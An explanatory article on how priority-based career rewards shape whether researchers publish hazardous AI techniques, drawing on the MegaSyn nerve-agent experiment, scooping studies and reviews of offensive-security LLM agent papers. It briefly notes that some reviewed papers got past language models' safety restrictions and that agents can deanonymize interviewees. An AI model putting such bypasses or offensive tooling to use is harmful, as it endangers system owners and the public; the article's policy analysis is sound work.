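# Career Incentives and the Publication of Hazardous AI Techniques

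## What is a hazardous AI technique, and what does publishing one involve?

A hazardous artificial intelligence (AI) technique is a method, result or tool whose details would materially help someone cause serious harm. Most AI research is harmless or useful, but some of it could help a stranger design a weapon or break into computers. AI researchers, like other scientists, build their careers on what they publish, and most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. A researcher who withholds a hazardous result therefore usually gives up the credit for it. There is little direct evidence from AI on how career rewards affect the publication of such techniques. Much of what people know comes from computer security and virology, where researchers faced the same conflict earlier.

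In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, produced a hazardous result without having meant to work on weapons. The organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference series on how new science affects the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, had asked the company to talk about how someone might misuse its software, MegaSyn. MegaSyn is a generative model that learns from known drug molecules and proposes new ones. It normally gives a candidate a lower score if the molecule looks likely to be toxic. For the talk, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, reversed that penalty and left the program running overnight. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours on a 2015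 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, a good number of which scored as more toxic than VX.

Ekins and Urbina did not use the computer to narrow the list down, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. In March 2022, they and two co-authors published a short commentary in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* outlining the experiment. They left out the new molecules and some details of the approach, but showed them to the journal's reviewers. Ekins recalled in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the Swiss institute behind the conference approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more than the authors already had.

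The list went into an encrypted file on a computer with no internet connection. White House officials asked for a copy during a briefing that March, but Ekins refused, and he also turned down other scientists. He explained in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that telling people how to do it was bad enough, but a chemist who had the list would only have to work out which molecules were easiest to make.

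Experts disagree about how dangerous the experiment was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the commentary too alarmist. She compared the list to the ingredients of a very difficult cake, and said that scientists who tried to make existing agents even slightly more harmful often failed. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that the routes to traditional chemical weapons are already known and partly public, so an attacker would find those easier than anything new. One of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the commentary. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University disagreed in Scientific American, arguing that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer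 drug design, rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not whether these particular molecules are toxic. The case is therefore poor evidence about how likely an AI-designed weapon is, but much better evidence about the choice its authors faced, because they had to make that choice before anyone could settle the argument.

### What exactly is hazardous

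*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. If MegaSyn's toxicity scores are mostly wrong, the list is less of an information hazard than it first appeared to Urbina, because the definition covers only true information. Even then, the finding that the reversal takes one evening would still be true.

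MegaSyn is also dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Urbina had earlier used it to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease. But the label is broad, since most research could be misused in some way, as Brackmann and colleagues observe. The US government's May 2024 policy, which the National Academies quote, defines dual use research almost as broadly, and its title adds the words "of concern" to mark the research that needs oversight. A technique is hazardous when its details would substantially help someone attempting serious harm, which depends on what that person could already do without them.

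Withholding means keeping some or all details of a finished result from the public, temporarily or indefinitely. Its effect depends on whether the researcher withholds a hazardous finding, method, trained model or dataset. A finding fits in a sentence, and nobody can make it secret again once it is public. Using a method takes some skill, and often data and computing power. A person can use a trained model with very little understanding of how it works, but its owner can keep it on a private server and control who uses it. Developers can use a dataset to train any number of models, including ones its makers did not anticipate.

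Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, make a similar separation for chemistry, and their results show how protecting one object can leave another exposed. Filters on what users ask and receive offer no protection once anyone can download the model. If the most dangerous entries are removed from a dataset, a model trained on the rest can still extrapolate to them. Campbell and colleagues got better protection by keeping the sensitive entries and adding random noise to them, which made predictions worse in that region. They tested the method on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, a harmless stand-in for toxicity, so it has not yet been shown to work on toxicity itself.

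The drug-discovery authors withheld less than the encrypted file suggests. They kept back the list and part of the method, but they published the finding, and similar open-source programs and public toxicity data were already available. Ekins told Radiolab that anyone, anywhere, could do the same. If he is right, withholding the details made the work harder to repeat but didn't prevent it. That can still be worthwhile, since many people who might use the withheld material would never do the work needed to recreate it.

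### The layers of a publication

Publication in AI usually involves more than a journal article. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from a coalition of companies and research groups, also counts preprints (papers posted online before review), blog posts and open-source code as publication. A team can release these at different times and to different people. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, treat what to release, when and to whom as separate decisions, and they warn that a simple choice between releasing and not releasing polarises the debate. The content of a result also has layers, ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

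| Layer | What it gives a reader | In the drug-discovery case |
|---|---|---|
| That a result exists | Knowledge that the goal is within reach | Public |
| What it achieves | Its speed, cost and strength | Public: 40,000 candidates in under six hours |
| The general idea | A direction to work in | Public: reverse the toxicity penalty |
| The full method | Enough to rebuild it without much guesswork | Reviewers saw more than readers |
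| Code and data | A working copy to run and alter | The company kept its program; similar software and public data already existed |
| Trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The finished system, with no training to do | The company kept control of its own models |

The list of molecules has no row of its own, which is a weakness of any such ladder. The list is an output of the system, and in this case the authors guarded it more closely than anything else.

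Even the top row carries some risk. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to repeat it. He also describes an attention hazard, in which a publication adds no new facts but directs a would-be attacker to a potent method among the vast number available. Secrecy can also backfire, because a clumsy attempt to hide an idea signals that it is valuable. The author's credit at this level depends on whether anyone believes the claim, which for a bare announcement depends largely on the author's reputation.

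Ekins and his colleagues received a great deal of recognition for their drug-discovery paper, even though it left out the most sensitive content. Ekins's slides list a talk in Paris to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials), an invitation to a workshop in The Hague on AI in chemistry, approaches from companies about collaboration, coverage in *The Economist* and the *Washington Post*, and a telephone call from the FBI. But the paper was recognized as a warning, which readers can appreciate without being able to repeat the experiment. Ekins also runs his own company and had no appointment committee to satisfy. A doctoral student whose contribution is a better algorithm could not expect the same treatment for a paper that left out the algorithm.

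For that student, the general idea is the contribution that other researchers cite and build on, and that a rival team might publish first. The idea alone is also enough for some attackers. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates risk even without a detailed specification, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the rest. Disclosing the idea therefore sharply increases both credit and risk. It is also the hardest layer to leave out, since little of a methods paper would remain without it.

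Sharing code and data along with a written method appears to make a result easier to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), a team tried to reproduce published AI studies and succeeded with 86% of those that shared both code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. These percentages come from small counts, which *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives as six of seven and five of fifteen, so one different outcome in the smaller group would change its rate by 14 points. The team also measured ordinary replication, not attempted misuse. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, and code that helps people reproduce a result for honest purposes also helps those who want to misuse it.

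Releasing code and data also earns a different kind of credit, because others can then check a claim and use it. Researchers increasingly expect it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* recommends that authors share both by default and be required to justify it when they cannot. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that the proportion of empirical AI papers using open datasets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. An author who withholds something for a good safety reason can look to outsiders much like an author with a weak result.

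The protection from withholding code is probably shrinking too. *NatureBench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, describes earlier tests of the same kind, including PaperBench, in which agents try to reconstruct papers from a leading machine-learning conference from scratch. An attacker whose agent does this well needs the original code much less than a human working alone would, so publishing a full written method comes close to releasing the code.

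Trained weights and ready-made programs matter most for people with little skill. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, software that can be used directly for harm helps attackers with minimal technical ability or only a casual motive, while code, training data and models help those who have some ability but no good researchers. In one of their examples, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video in real time, had existed for three years by 2019, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product and its makers had not shared their code. By contrast, convincing synthetic faces spread to people with no expertise once websites offered them at a click. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an access ratchet because wider access generally cannot be undone.

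Holding back these lower layers does much less to stop the best-resourced attackers. Campbell and colleagues concede that a state could rebuild the datasets and models itself, and they aim their safeguards at individuals and small groups, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The risk of a layer also depends on what other people have already published. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that each seem innocent can combine into something dangerous. MegaSyn's toxicity models seemed innocent because their purpose was to keep poisonous drugs away from patients.

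Credit does not rise in proportion to risk. Releasing weights can add a lot of risk from unskilled users and bring the author many grateful ones, but it adds little to a claim to have had the idea first. This is a judgement about how credit works, and it won't hold everywhere, because in some areas of AI the released model is the achievement. Where it does hold, an author can withhold the lowest layers, such as the weights, and keep most of the credit, but would lose nearly all of it by withholding the idea.

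### Private credit and public harm

An author gets the credit for publishing a hazardous technique, while most of the possible harm falls on other people. The credit starts to arrive on the day of publication. The harm, if it comes at all, may come years later through someone the author has never met, and nobody may ever trace it back to the paper. Economists call such harm an externality. It falls on people who had no say in the decision, so the person deciding has little reason to take it into account. Authors do have consciences, and Ekins told Radiolab that he lost sleep and did not want to be the person responsible. But conscience varies among researchers, and the fear that another team will publish first works against it.

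The public benefits of a paper also fall largely on other people. Colleagues build on it and defenders may learn from it, but the author's reward reflects only part of that benefit, so the mismatch does not by itself prove that researchers publish too much. Whether a given release helps attackers more than defenders varies with the field. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed adding the price of the public risk to a project's cost, so that whoever pays for the work would see it. An official assessment, or an insurer selling compulsory liability cover, would set that price. The proposal was made with risky influenza experiments in mind, for which a US government-sponsored evaluation had quantified the risks but not the benefits. Neither had been quantified for the 40,000 molecules, and the experts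 whom journalists consulted disagreed about whether to worry.

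## How do research careers reward publishing first?

Scientific knowledge is hard to sell because anyone can use it for free once it is published, and patents cover few basic discoveries. The reward for a discovery is therefore largely credit. Sociologists call the credit for being recognised as first "priority".

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that recognition is the only property right a scientist keeps in a discovery, because publishing gives away all the others. That helps explain why people with little money to gain have fought so hard over who made a discovery first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) mentions Newton's dispute with Leibniz over calculus and a much more recent one over the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

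In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1985) contrasted scientists, who add to a stock of knowledge open to everyone, with technologists, who want the income a discovery can bring its owner. A technologist can profit from keeping a discovery secret, but a scientist normally has to reveal a finding to claim it, so a reward for priority also rewards disclosure. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) also describe the priority rule as an incentive scheme for disclosure.

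Dasgupta and David's later paper, *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), explains why the runner-up gets so little credit. Suppose two teams solve the same problem and one publishes a few months after the other. Readers can't tell whether the slower team would have succeeded without seeing the first paper, so even a community that wanted to share the credit would struggle to do it fairly.

The rule gets knowledge out quickly. According to Scientific American, some of its defenders also think it gives society the best return on its investment in science, because the rewards go to those who benefit society most. But that argument holds only if important discoveries are also beneficial. Other researchers can admire a hazardous technique for being new, difficult and useful to their own work, and its inventor would get the usual credit.

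### How credit becomes a career

Credit for research helps academics earn a living mainly when committees decide whom to hire, promote or fund. Trueblood, Allison and colleagues, in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (2025), name publications, citations and grants as the major factors in tenure (a permanent post) and promotion. A good publication record helps win a grant, and the grant pays for the work that becomes the next publication. Missing an early paper can therefore also reduce a researcher's chances of winning later grants and publishing later papers.

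Trueblood and colleagues trace the practice of counting papers to Charles Babbage, who proposed in 1830 that the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, publish an annual count of its members' articles and sort the members into classes accordingly. In the early nineteenth century, candidates for elected positions at the Society mostly described their contributions to knowledge in prose. By the middle of the century, nearly all of them sent lists of publications instead. After the Second World War, universities hired far more staff and needed a way to compare people whose work the assessors had no time to read.

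Counting still appeals to institutions mainly because judging whether a paper is good takes time and expertise. They rely instead on stand-ins such as citation counts and the impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. Trueblood and colleagues argue that, as a result, publishing serves two goals that often conflict: spreading knowledge and establishing the author's credentials. A researcher pursuing the second has reason to split one study into several papers, give colleagues authorship they barely earned, or leave a negative result unpublished. The system therefore already encourages researchers to withhold dull results, which make poor credentials, but offers no comparable reward for withholding striking ones.

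Immigration rules can add to the pressure to publish. The United States offers permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability", and an applicant without a major prize must meet at least three of ten criteria. Two of these are writing scholarly articles and making original contributions of major significance, and applicants commonly use citation counts as evidence of the second. Having one fewer paper may therefore affect where a foreign doctoral student can live as well as where she can work.

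### How the reward works in AI

AI researchers also build their careers on publications, but their most prestigious outlets are a few annual conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where reviewers assess full papers much as journal reviewers do. NeurIPS organisers reported about 21,500 main-track submissions in 2025 and accepted roughly a quarter. AAAI, a large general AI conference, had more than 23,000 papers under review for its January 2026 meeting and accepted fewer than a fifth.

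These outcomes matter to departments too. CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments, counts the papers their staff publish at selected conferences. There is much less direct evidence of how AI hiring committees weigh one paper against another.

A rejected author may wait months for another suitable deadline while other groups work on the same problem. Preprints solve this because the server dates the paper, so the authors can claim priority before any reviewer has read it. Trueblood and colleagues report that in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data), preprints and conference proceedings are already more reputable than journals, and some influential papers exist only as preprints. When the publisher Springer Nature launched *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, thousands of researchers signed a statement refusing to engage with it, because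 a for-profit journal went against the field's custom of making research freely available. The drug-discovery team published its nerve-agent commentary in that journal three years later.

The field's reliance on benchmarks, shared tests that produce a score, strengthens the case for full disclosure. Trueblood and colleagues point out that when a technique sets a new record, other groups want to reproduce it, and their attempts can partly substitute for peer review. Withholding the details makes it harder for these groups to check the result.

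### What it costs to come second

Economists long modelled scientific races as winner-take-all, but hardly anyone had measured the reward for finishing first. It is difficult to measure because two papers on the same question often differ in method, and a team that loses a race may abandon its work without leaving a record. Hill and Stein overcame both problems in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

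Structural biologists deposit their results in a shared archive called the Protein Data Bank. Journals require this before publication, so the archive also holds finished projects that never became papers. It records the date a team deposited its structure and the date the structure became public, usually two to six months later. Until then, even the journal's reviewers cannot see the data. The archive also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino-acid sequences (the chains of building blocks that fold into proteins), so researchers can test objectively whether two teams were solving the same problem.

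Hill and Stein counted a race when one team's structure became public after a second team had already deposited its own version of the same or a very similar protein. The second team had been scooped, or beaten to publication. Because it had already finished, it would probably have been first without the rival. Hill and Stein excluded near-ties of less than two weeks, which left 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the projects they examined.

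In one race, two teams sought the structure of a pair of proteins that work together to break down chemicals. A team at Leiden University collected its experimental data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, one week before Leiden, and released it two months before Leiden did. The Leiden team wrote in its paper that the two structures were essentially identical. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's paper in the much less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

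Across all the races, scooped projects received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winners. The winners averaged 28.8 citations, which implies about 22.8 for the scooped projects, or 44% of the combined total. Scooped projects were also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the field's ten leading journals. Most were still published, at a rate only 2.6 percentage points below the winners' 88%.

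Winning teams came somewhat more often from top-50 universities and might have attracted more citations even if they had lost. Adjusting for this and many other differences reduced the losing team's estimated citation loss only slightly, from roughly 25% to 21%. Among evenly matched teams, the winner still received about 55% of the citations. A hidden advantage could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be unlike anything Hill and Stein could observe.

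Reputation affected how the laboratories' citations were divided. A well-known laboratory that scooped an obscure one received 65% of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46%.

Journal decisions seem to cause most of the penalty for being scooped. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the scooped paper received about 16% fewer citations, but the gap fell to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Some scooped papers appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the rival published. Editors at top journals apparently reject work submitted after a rival has published.

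Delay made the loss larger. Papers released within a month of the winner had no measurable citation disadvantage, whereas those released about eight months later had roughly 50% fewer citations. Some teams may have chosen to delay, perhaps because they thought less of the project, so lost time may not explain the whole difference. Still, this result matters more than the 21% average to someone considering a safety delay. A researcher who holds a finished method for most of a year, and then sees a rival publish it, is closer to the eight-month case. If she withholds it indefinitely, she also loses the runner-up's 44%.

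Over the next five years, scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their other work. The loss was 34% for those who had been publishing for seven years or less, compared with 16% for more experienced colleagues. These newer scientists were also 12% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences during those years. Scientists who carried on published about as many papers as before. At ten years the estimates were smaller and too imprecise to show whether the damage lasted. Still, losing a single race appears to harm researchers early in their careers, when they have the least reputation to fall back on.

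### What researchers fear

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. On average, respondents put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27%, and expected 59% fewer citations than the winner if that happened. The corresponding figures in the archive data were about 3% and 21%. The published paper reports 822 survey respondents, although Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), a summary from Hill's business school, gives 877.

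The expected loss from the race at submission is the chance of losing multiplied by the size of the loss. The feared loss is 0.27 × 0.59, or about 16% of a paper's citations, which is roughly 25 times the measured loss of 0.03 × 0.21, or about 0.6%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the biologists, because the survey described an excellent project that lost to a paper in *Science* early in the process. Hill and Stein therefore selected the real races that most resembled that scenario.

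| | What scientists expected | All projects | Races most like the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the race | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Citations lost if scooped | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |
| Expected loss of citations | About 16% | About 0.6% | About 1.1% |

Even on the fairer comparison, the fear of losing citations is about 14 times too large. But scooped papers also lose prestige. In those same races, they appeared in journals with impact factors 1.2 standard deviations lower, against 0.19 in the full sample, and a committee that looks first at the journal's name would notice. The biologists overestimated this loss too, expecting a drop of nearly three standard deviations.

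The 3% figure also covers only the last stretch before publication. Where the dates allowed a comparison, Hill and Stein found 1,778 teams that had lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, and 979 that had lost after depositing one. Teams that gave up and never deposited a structure aren't counted. The citation gap for the earlier losses was 28%. If the overall risk were three times as high, at 9%, and losing reduced citations by 28%, the expected loss would still be only about 2.5% of citations. So the late-stage estimate is too low for a whole project, but this correction doesn't bring it near 16%.

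Only about 9% of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to answer. Respondents may also have defined being scooped more broadly, for example by including a competitor publishing a related insight about the same protein. Even so, the gap between the expected and measured effects of being scooped is large, and researchers decide when to publish based on what they expect. Hill told Kellogg Insight that scientists think the consequences are catastrophic "when they're probably not".

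### Would the risk be higher in AI?

The chance of losing a race is probably higher than 3% in AI. Growing a protein crystal can take months of trial and error, and a rival can't skip that work by reading an abstract, whereas someone with enough computing power can test many machine-learning ideas in days. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive. In the survey, 80% said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication, so competitors seldom had a preprint to learn from. AI researchers post preprints constantly, and large numbers of them work on the same public benchmarks.

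The penalty for publishing second could be larger or smaller in AI than in structural biology. It could be larger because a second paper proposing the same algorithm may add little if anyone can already run the first team's code, whereas experimental scientists value a second protein structure for confirming the first. It could be smaller because two AI teams can reach the same benchmark score by different methods and both have something new to report, whereas a protein has one correct structure. Hill and Stein make a similar point about economics, where they suspect the penalty is smaller because papers on one question are less interchangeable. Some AI conferences also tell reviewers not to penalise authors for overlooking very recent work, which gives a runner-up some protection.

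A researcher can avoid much of the remaining risk of being scooped by quickly posting a preprint, but one who takes several months to consider whether a method is safe stays exposed throughout. No one appears to have repeated the Protein Data Bank study for AI, so the size of that risk is unknown. The 3% figure is probably a low estimate for a crowded AI topic, and the 21% figure is a much less certain guide.

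### Competition and careful work

Fear of a rival can also change how scientists do their work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied this using the same archive, which scores every structure on technical quality. One measure is resolution, which works much like the resolution of a photograph. Authors can't improve these scores by writing a more persuasive paper.

They began with a simple model of a scientist deciding when to stop. A longer project produces better work but gives a competitor more time to publish. In slightly simplified notation, the scientist chooses the working time *m* that maximises

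*e*^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]

Here *P* is the importance of the project and *Q*(*m*) is the quality she reaches after working for time *m*. The first term discounts later rewards at a rate *r*. The chance of finishing first, π, falls as she takes longer. The winner and the runner-up receive shares *a* and *b* of the project's value.

If *a* and *b* were equal, the part in brackets would be the same whoever won, so a rival would give her no reason to hurry. The wider the gap between them, the more she gains by stopping early. The project's importance, *P*, multiplies everything, so it doesn't change the best stopping time on its own. But important projects attract more competitors, who make waiting riskier. The model therefore predicts that scientists will be least careful when working on the most important problems.

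The archive data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's promise from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins near the top of this scale were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams also finished the promising proteins more than two months faster, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

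Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. To test this, the economists turned to structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with mapping a wide range of proteins. Their scientists depended less on publishing first, and only about a fifth of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths elsewhere. Quality fell less steeply with promise in these groups, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the whole decline. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024), an earlier draft of the study, reports that quality was similar in both kinds of team for the least promising proteins and that the gap widened as promise increased. The difference attributable to competition was about 0.4 standard deviations.

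That is probably the better estimate, because it removes the part of the decline that both kinds of team shared. It may be too low, since the genomics groups published some papers and so had some reason to race. These groups also released their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they often didn't stop to write a paper. So scientists with less interest in priority were not slower to share their results.

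The published version adds an experiment in which Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed to researchers from several fields. Participants who believed it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to proteins, though answers about a hypothetical project are weaker evidence than behavior on a real one. Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

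A check for possible misuse also takes time and doesn't improve the paper's standing with reviewers. Neither study measured such checks, but researchers who cut short the checks that protect their own reputation probably wouldn't be more patient with one that mainly protects strangers. Determining whether this leads them to publish hazardous methods would require evidence about those methods.

### What scientists will pay to publish

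If publishing is part of a scientist's reward, some scientists should accept lower salaries in return for it. This is hard to test by comparing different people, because the best candidates tend to receive better offers in every respect, which could make it look as if freedom to publish came with higher pay. The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by surveying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once. He compared the offers each person received, which held the candidate's ability constant.

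In Stern's study, jobs with more scientific freedom paid about 20% less. Not all of that difference was for publishing, because Stern's measures of freedom also included whether scientists could continue their existing projects. The difference also reflects both enjoyment and self-interest, since a biologist who continues to publish in industry keeps open the option of returning to a university. If a researcher withheld a result, a company or university could compensate her for lost career prospects with money or promotion, but it would be harder to replace the pleasure of showing colleagues what she had found.

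Later work suggests that individual scientists differ widely from the average. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked doctoral candidates about hypothetical industry jobs and found that the extra pay they wanted for giving up publication varied widely. These were stated preferences, whereas Stern had looked at actual offers, but the variation is believable because some people leave academia when they are tired of writing papers.

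Employers have to bargain over these preferences. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses the conflict between a firm that wants to protect its knowledge and an employee who wants to publish it. AI companies can offer salaries that few biology employers could match, so the 20% may not apply to AI. But if the preference for publishing varies as much among AI researchers as among biologists, a pay rise that persuades one researcher to keep a dangerous method private could still leave another looking for a job where she can publish.

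## Do career rewards lead researchers to publish hazardous AI methods?

A researcher who wants credit might choose a hazardous topic because papers about it are easier to publish. She might release more detail than anyone needs to check or use the result, or publish sooner than she would without rivals. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. People who blame the pressure to publish often treat them as one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), for instance, states that "publish or perish" overshadows the question of why anyone is pursuing a project, but does not measure the effect.

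### Choosing a hazardous topic

No study of AI seems to show that researchers move into hazardous areas when the rewards there rise, or that hiring committees favour people who work in them. Such a study would be the best evidence on whether career rewards influence researchers' choice of topic. The closest substitute is a count of papers in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026), which classified the work cited in 16 overview articles on AI security. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 attack papers, which show how to make an AI system fail or leak data, and 518 defence papers, which show how to prevent this, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

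The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depended heavily on where they appeared. Security conferences and journals had 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI conferences and journals had close to equal numbers. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Computer vision was the exception within AI, with more than four attack papers for every defence paper at its conference CVPR.

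Zhang's explanation is that attacks are easier to publish. An attack paper only has to show one system failing, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. A student who needs to publish soon would therefore do better to work on attacks. This is plausible, but Zhang inferred it from the counts and from comments in the overview articles, not from evidence about researchers' careers. The counts also depend on which overviews Zhang chose, since one supplied 172 attack papers and another 162 defence papers.

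The imbalance between attack and defence papers may also have causes other than career rewards. A field may need to learn how its systems fail before it can protect them, and companies often keep their defences private, so the public literature undercounts them. Zhang objects to the first explanation because the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when the field was maturing. But most attack papers aren't hazardous in the sense used here, since many describe a weakness that does little harm or that the system's owner can fix. The imbalance suggests that some reviewers prefer attack papers, but it doesn't show that career rewards draw researchers towards dangerous work.

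Some researchers say they avoid work that could easily be misused. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Asked how they prevented misuse of their work, 22.7% said they chose tasks they thought less open to it, the most common precaution. A larger group, 31.8%, took no steps. Only 48 of the 256 people who opened the survey finished it, and they were probably more interested in misuse than their colleagues.

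### Releasing more detail than necessary

To support the claim about detail, a study would need to find authors who released material that neither reviewers nor defenders needed, and who would have lost credit by holding it back. No one has done this for AI, but there is a good record of what authors release in one hazardous area, AI agents for penetration testing. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The agents combine a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, with a program that lets it operate security tools. They are dual-use because a criminal can run the same agent without permission.

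*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) covered 15 of these prototypes. A 2026 version, *Recognition Without Mitigation*, expanded the review to 54 papers, of which 35 came from Scopus, an index of academic publications, and 19 were preprints that cited either of two early papers on the subject. The reviewers scored each paper on 11 items, including whether its authors recognised possible misuse, what they released and what they offered defenders. Two AI models also scored the papers as a check, and the reviewers went through every disagreement.

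Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only eight (15%) contained a concrete countermeasure, which in four cases was withholding the code. Far more papers (91%) included precautions for the researchers' own laboratories. Only 7% documented how the researchers had weighed harms against benefits and decided to go ahead.

Authors released their code for 21 of the papers (39%) and printed their prompts, the written instructions that steer the model, in another six (11%). Four teams (7%) withheld material, citing security. For the remaining 23 papers (43%), authors provided neither code nor prompts and gave no security reason for leaving them out.

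The same data show whether authors who acknowledged the danger were more careful about release. They weren't.

| | Released code or prompts | Did not release them | Share that released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised dual use | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| Did not recognise it | 8 | 15 | 35% |

A gap at least this wide would appear by chance in roughly one sample in ten, so it is suggestive at best. Five of the papers came from Happe's research group, which favours openness, and all five acknowledged dual use and released their material. Without them, the gap narrows to 54% against 35%. Careful researchers may also be more likely both to discuss ethics and to tidy up their code for others. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that researchers release attack tools mainly because they never thought of misuse.

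The 23 papers with no code, no prompts and no security reason for omitting them are harder to reconcile with the claim about careers, because they were published anyway. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 36% of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language systems had no usable code. Some had no link, and others linked to a dead page or an empty folder. If more than a third of these papers could pass peer review without working code, the need to publish can't be forcing other researchers to release theirs. Releasing code may still bring extra citations or goodwill, which neither review measured.

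A few researchers have explained why they published some of their hazardous work and withheld the rest. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents could identify some participants in a set of interviews released by the AI company Anthropic. Its author reasoned that motivated attackers could discover this for themselves, and published the finding but withheld the tools and code and told Anthropic about the problem. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can influence the sources that AI search engines cite. Its authors argued that manipulators could already buy the know-how and that defenders needed the measurements, but they withheld their templates for generating content. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention other researchers who released code but deliberately made it difficult for non-experts to use.

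None of these authors withheld the general idea, which fits what AI researchers say they expect of each other. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and found that 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of trained models. So the pressure to disclose is strongest for the general idea, which also earns most of the credit. Reviews of published papers can't show how often researchers withheld an idea altogether, because those ideas left no paper to count.

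### Releasing too soon

Evidence on timing is the weakest. The scooping studies found that competition made structural biologists finish sooner and do poorer work, but no one seems to have measured whether AI researchers rush out hazardous methods in the same way. Researchers could study this using preprint servers, which record when a paper was posted, and code repositories, which often show when the main work was finished. They could check whether the interval between the two shrinks after a rival posts something similar, and whether it shrinks as much for hazardous methods as for harmless ones.

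The available evidence is a record of steps that researchers left out. None of the 80 NLP papers that Lent and colleagues read reported warning the owner of an affected system before publication. In nine of the 54 papers Happe reviewed, the researchers got past a language model's safety restrictions, and none of them reported this to the model's provider. Either haste or habit could explain these omissions. Some of the NLP researchers tested models they had trained themselves, so they had no outside owner to warn. Others tested older models that are still in wide circulation, such as Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa, and could have told those companies.

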